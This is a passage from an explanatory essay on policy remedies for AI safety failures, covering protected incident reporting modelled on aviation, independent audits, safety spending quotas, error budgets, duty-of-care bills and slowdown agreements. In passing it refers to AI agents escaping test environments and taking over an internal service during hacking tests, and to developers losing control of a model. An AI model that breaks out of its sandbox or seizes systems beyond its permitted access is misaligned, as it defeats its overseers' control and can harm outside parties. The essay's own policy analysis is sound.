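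Critics can fairly object that prosecutors may convict the wrong people. The Soviet court jailed Chernobyl's staff but none of the reactor's designers, and only Vasquez faced criminal punishment after the Tempe crash. Sanders and Casar's bill is better targeted because it names decision-makers and also threatens the company. But a company could still require a mid-level safety officer to sign every approval, then blame that officer after an accident.

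### What pilots can admit

Punishment can also make people hide mistakes. A recklessness standard gives executives a reason to avoid warnings, because an executive who never receives a warning is harder to convict than one who reads it. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only with evidence that it was deliberate.

Rewards, like threats, can discourage people from reporting accidents. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding people for being accident-free can have this effect. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School added that people also keep quiet because they fear seeming incompetent or negative.

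American aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s by excusing some mistakes in return for a report. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's crew, just as the memo about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse never reached the people who needed it.

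The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It soon handed the system to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, and NASA's analysts remove the identifying details before sharing it.

Someone who reports a violation can avoid a fine or suspension if they meet the FAA's conditions:

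- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA can still record the violation if it learns about it from another source, but it does not impose a penalty. It may not use the report itself as evidence unless the case involves an accident or a crime.

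These conditions resemble Reason's just culture because they separate honest error from deliberate violation before anyone knows which pilot will need the protection. A similar rule could protect an AI engineer who left an agent's permissions too broad by mistake, but not the engineer in the invented example who knowingly skipped the six-hour test.

NASA warns users of its database that the reports are not a representative sample. If reports of a confusing chart rise from 20 to 60 in a year, three times as many pilots may have been confused, or the share of confused pilots who report it may have risen from 10% to 30%. The reports therefore can't be used to measure whether flying has become safer, but they can identify hazards, and 20 reports of a confusing chart are enough reason to correct it.

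In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected aviation staff who reported their own errors, except in cases such as gross negligence. In the first year, reports at the country's air traffic control provider rose from about 15 to more than 900, according to guidance on just culture from GAIN, the aviation safety network. Most incidents had presumably gone unreported before. The opposite seems to have happened in the Netherlands, where, according to Sidney Dekker, controllers' reports fell by about half after prosecutors charged several of them over a 1998 incident at Schiphol airport. Both cases show that the threat of punishment affects what people report, but they don't establish how many accidents followed.

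AI companies would need to adapt the system, because AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend and have more reason to fear their employer. An American version would have to protect them from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidential information. The Associated Press lists mandatory incident reporting among the leading federal proposals. This duty would probably fall on companies, and it would work better if the engineer who first notices a problem could safely tell someone.

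### Auditors and a budget for safety

Other proposals are based on the assumption that AI companies are badly run and that outsiders can detect this. Trump and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, an arrangement Trump has described as "self-policing". The accord was in place at the start of December, but a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

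Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations had already told the Senate on 16 September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted mandatory independent audits under standards set by the government, and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. That would matter in a state such as Illinois, where the law requires annual audits.

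*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. It proposes periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. It also proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including internal models, decision records and how it allocates computing power, and interview staff. An auditor with that access could have asked who approved the restart of OpenAI's hacking tests on 7 July, a question that METR and Redwood's review did not cover.

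The paper's highest levels of assurance, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or campaign for audits, so they have an interest in the proposal but are also unusually well placed to know what current audits miss.

California State Senator Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and accept independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. Legislators have not yet voted on it because the state's new session does not begin until 7 December.

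A quota would have made the most difference at a company like xAI, whose AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. It would have done less to prevent the breaches at OpenAI, which had already paid for monitors but did not run them on its hacking tests. A company can also meet a quota by relabeling existing work as safety. If it spends $500 million of a $10 billion research budget on safety, a 10% quota requires another $500 million, which managers could reach by hiring more safety researchers or by reclassifying work on making the product follow instructions. The independent verifier would have to decide whether such work counts.

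### Critics with the power to stop a launch

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) focus on what happens inside the company. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two kinds of case apart. The title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book in which the campaigner Ralph Nader attacked carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat good test scores as proof that a whole system is safe.

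One recommendation is to give some employees the job of looking for ways a project could fail. This works poorly when colleagues regard the criticism as a formality, and in experiments, appointed devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent was not genuine. Critics need information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision, and the company should agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive. Boisjoly and his colleagues had expertise and spoke up before the Challenger launch, but their managers could overrule them the same evening.

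Kroll and colleagues' most practical example is the "error budget" that large internet companies use to keep their services running. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. If engineers use up that allowance, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to explain why afterwards. Because everyone accepted the limit in advance, an engineer who wants to delay a launch doesn't have to argue the case from scratch.

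An AI company could treat escapes from its test environments the same way and stop testing after the first one. Under that rule, the takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 4 and 5 July would have stopped the tests until someone made the case for resuming them. However, companies keep to error budgets partly because they lose customers when a service fails. When the harm falls on outsiders, as at Hugging Face, managers have less reason to respect the limit, and Kroll and colleagues accept that regulation may be needed.

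Like Barkett and colleagues, they rely mostly on past disasters and have no comparison cases. They also overstate their case by writing that investigators of Chernobyl found no deviation from procedure, since INSAG concluded in 1992 that the crew had left too little absorbing material in the core.

### Compliance on paper

Under all these organisational remedies, a company can produce the documents without reducing the danger. Kroll and colleagues describe an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank. An auditor with a checklist could have confirmed that the bank had performed the test, but the bank responded to the result by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, and frightened depositors started a run that destroyed it.

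Auditors also have a reason to please whoever hires them. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that has supervised auditors of American companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

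An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such rules can work. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the regulator assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Chimney pollution is much easier to measure than an AI company's judgement, so the same changes may improve AI audits less.

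### A duty of care and the power to block a model

The remaining proposals assume that companies know how to be more careful but gain too little from it. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would create a duty of care for developers of the most capable models. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published the text by mid-September, and lawmakers still disagreed about overriding state laws in early December.

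The effect of a duty of care depends on who can enforce it. If victims can sue, the duty works much like the Hand formula, and courts will gradually decide which precautions a careful developer would take. If only a federal agency can act, developers have less to fear when the agency is short of staff or its leaders oppose regulation.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which cites reporting by Politico. The government could block a release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, an AI-enabled cyberattack or a developer losing control of its AI. An independent evaluator would report the danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to take the evidence to a federal judge. The developer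 could pay the evaluator as long as this did not affect the evaluator's independence, which is similar to how auditors were paid in Gujarat before the experiment. Anthropic was still lobbying for the draft in autumn 2026.

A threshold based only on the size of the harm leads to odd results. It would cover a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 billion in damage, where the expected damage is $2 million, but not a model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing $900 million, where the expected damage is $90 million. A high threshold does limit the government's power to interfere over minor harm, which may make the bill easier to pass, but it would leave most of the familiar failures to other laws. The total loss in the Key Largo crash was about $129 million, and Grok's sexualised images harmed many women without fitting any of the three categories.

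The three federal proposals also differ in who has to prove the case.

| Proposal | What stops a release | Who must persuade whom |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | No release without the new department's approval | The developer must persuade the department |
| Senate negotiators | The government blocks the model | The developer must persuade a court to lift the block |
| Anthropic | A federal judge orders a halt | The Commerce Department must persuade the judge |

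When little is known about a new model, Sanders and Casar's bill would keep it off the market, while Anthropic's would allow its release, much as a lack of evidence allowed the Challenger launch.

### Whether liability makes firms safer

Liability has been studied most in medicine, and the results are discouraging. Mello, Frakes and colleagues, in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no significant link between a higher risk of being sued and better care. By contrast, Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), found that after five American states capped some malpractice damages, preventable harm in their hospitals gradually became more common than in states without new caps.

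The effects may be weak partly because few victims sue. Localio and colleagues (1991) found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a claim, so most negligent injuries cost the hospital nothing in damages. Insurance weakens the effects further, since a careless doctor may pay much the same premium as a careful one. An AI company whose agent harms strangers may be even harder to sue, because the victims may never learn which company's model caused the harm.

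Penalties seem to work better when other firms hear about them and inspectors can check the rule. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about companies fined more than a set amount, usually $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared the areas around workplaces with fines just above and just below that amount. One press release reduced violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres by 73%, about as much as 210 inspections would have. Those employers could read which rule their neighbour had broken. AI developers have few rules that specific, and publicity about the 2026 breaches will change behaviour less if each company can say that its tests are set up differently.

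None of this research tests prison terms for executives. Sanders and Casar may be right that the threat of prison would make executives more careful, but the experience with protected reporting suggests that legislators should write the exceptions for honest error into the bill before prosecutors bring the first case.

### Agreements to slow down

Unlike liability, which changes what each company pays, an agreement between companies changes what their rivals do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such an agreement in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI's summary, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted his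 approval. By the start of December, the companies had signed the voluntary accord but had not announced a common schedule for slowing down.

If every developer waits an extra month, none loses its place, which avoids the problem that the race model describes. But patients may wait longer for a useful drug, and a developer outside the agreement can catch up. Casar acknowledged the first concern, telling reporters that his bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Trump is more worried about losing the lead over China, and told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to Roll Call, some people in the technology industry also oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders and Casar would address this by directing the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls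 in the meantime.

The other difficulty is that rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. A safety motive may therefore not protect AI companies that agree on release dates.

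Companies can also use cooperation to avoid safety work. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. An agreement among AI developers could likewise hold every company to a weak precaution, or keep newcomers out while the leaders went on selling their existing models.

Congress could resolve much of the antitrust problem by letting a public body set the pace of development, or by exempting safety-only agreements that a regulator has approved. A shared rule requiring developers to test the isolation of a hacking exercise before running it would do little harm to customers, and rivals could adopt it without discussing prices or launch dates. Unlike most of the nuclear utilities that cooperated through INPO, AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would need an outside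 party to check that rivals who promise to wait actually do.
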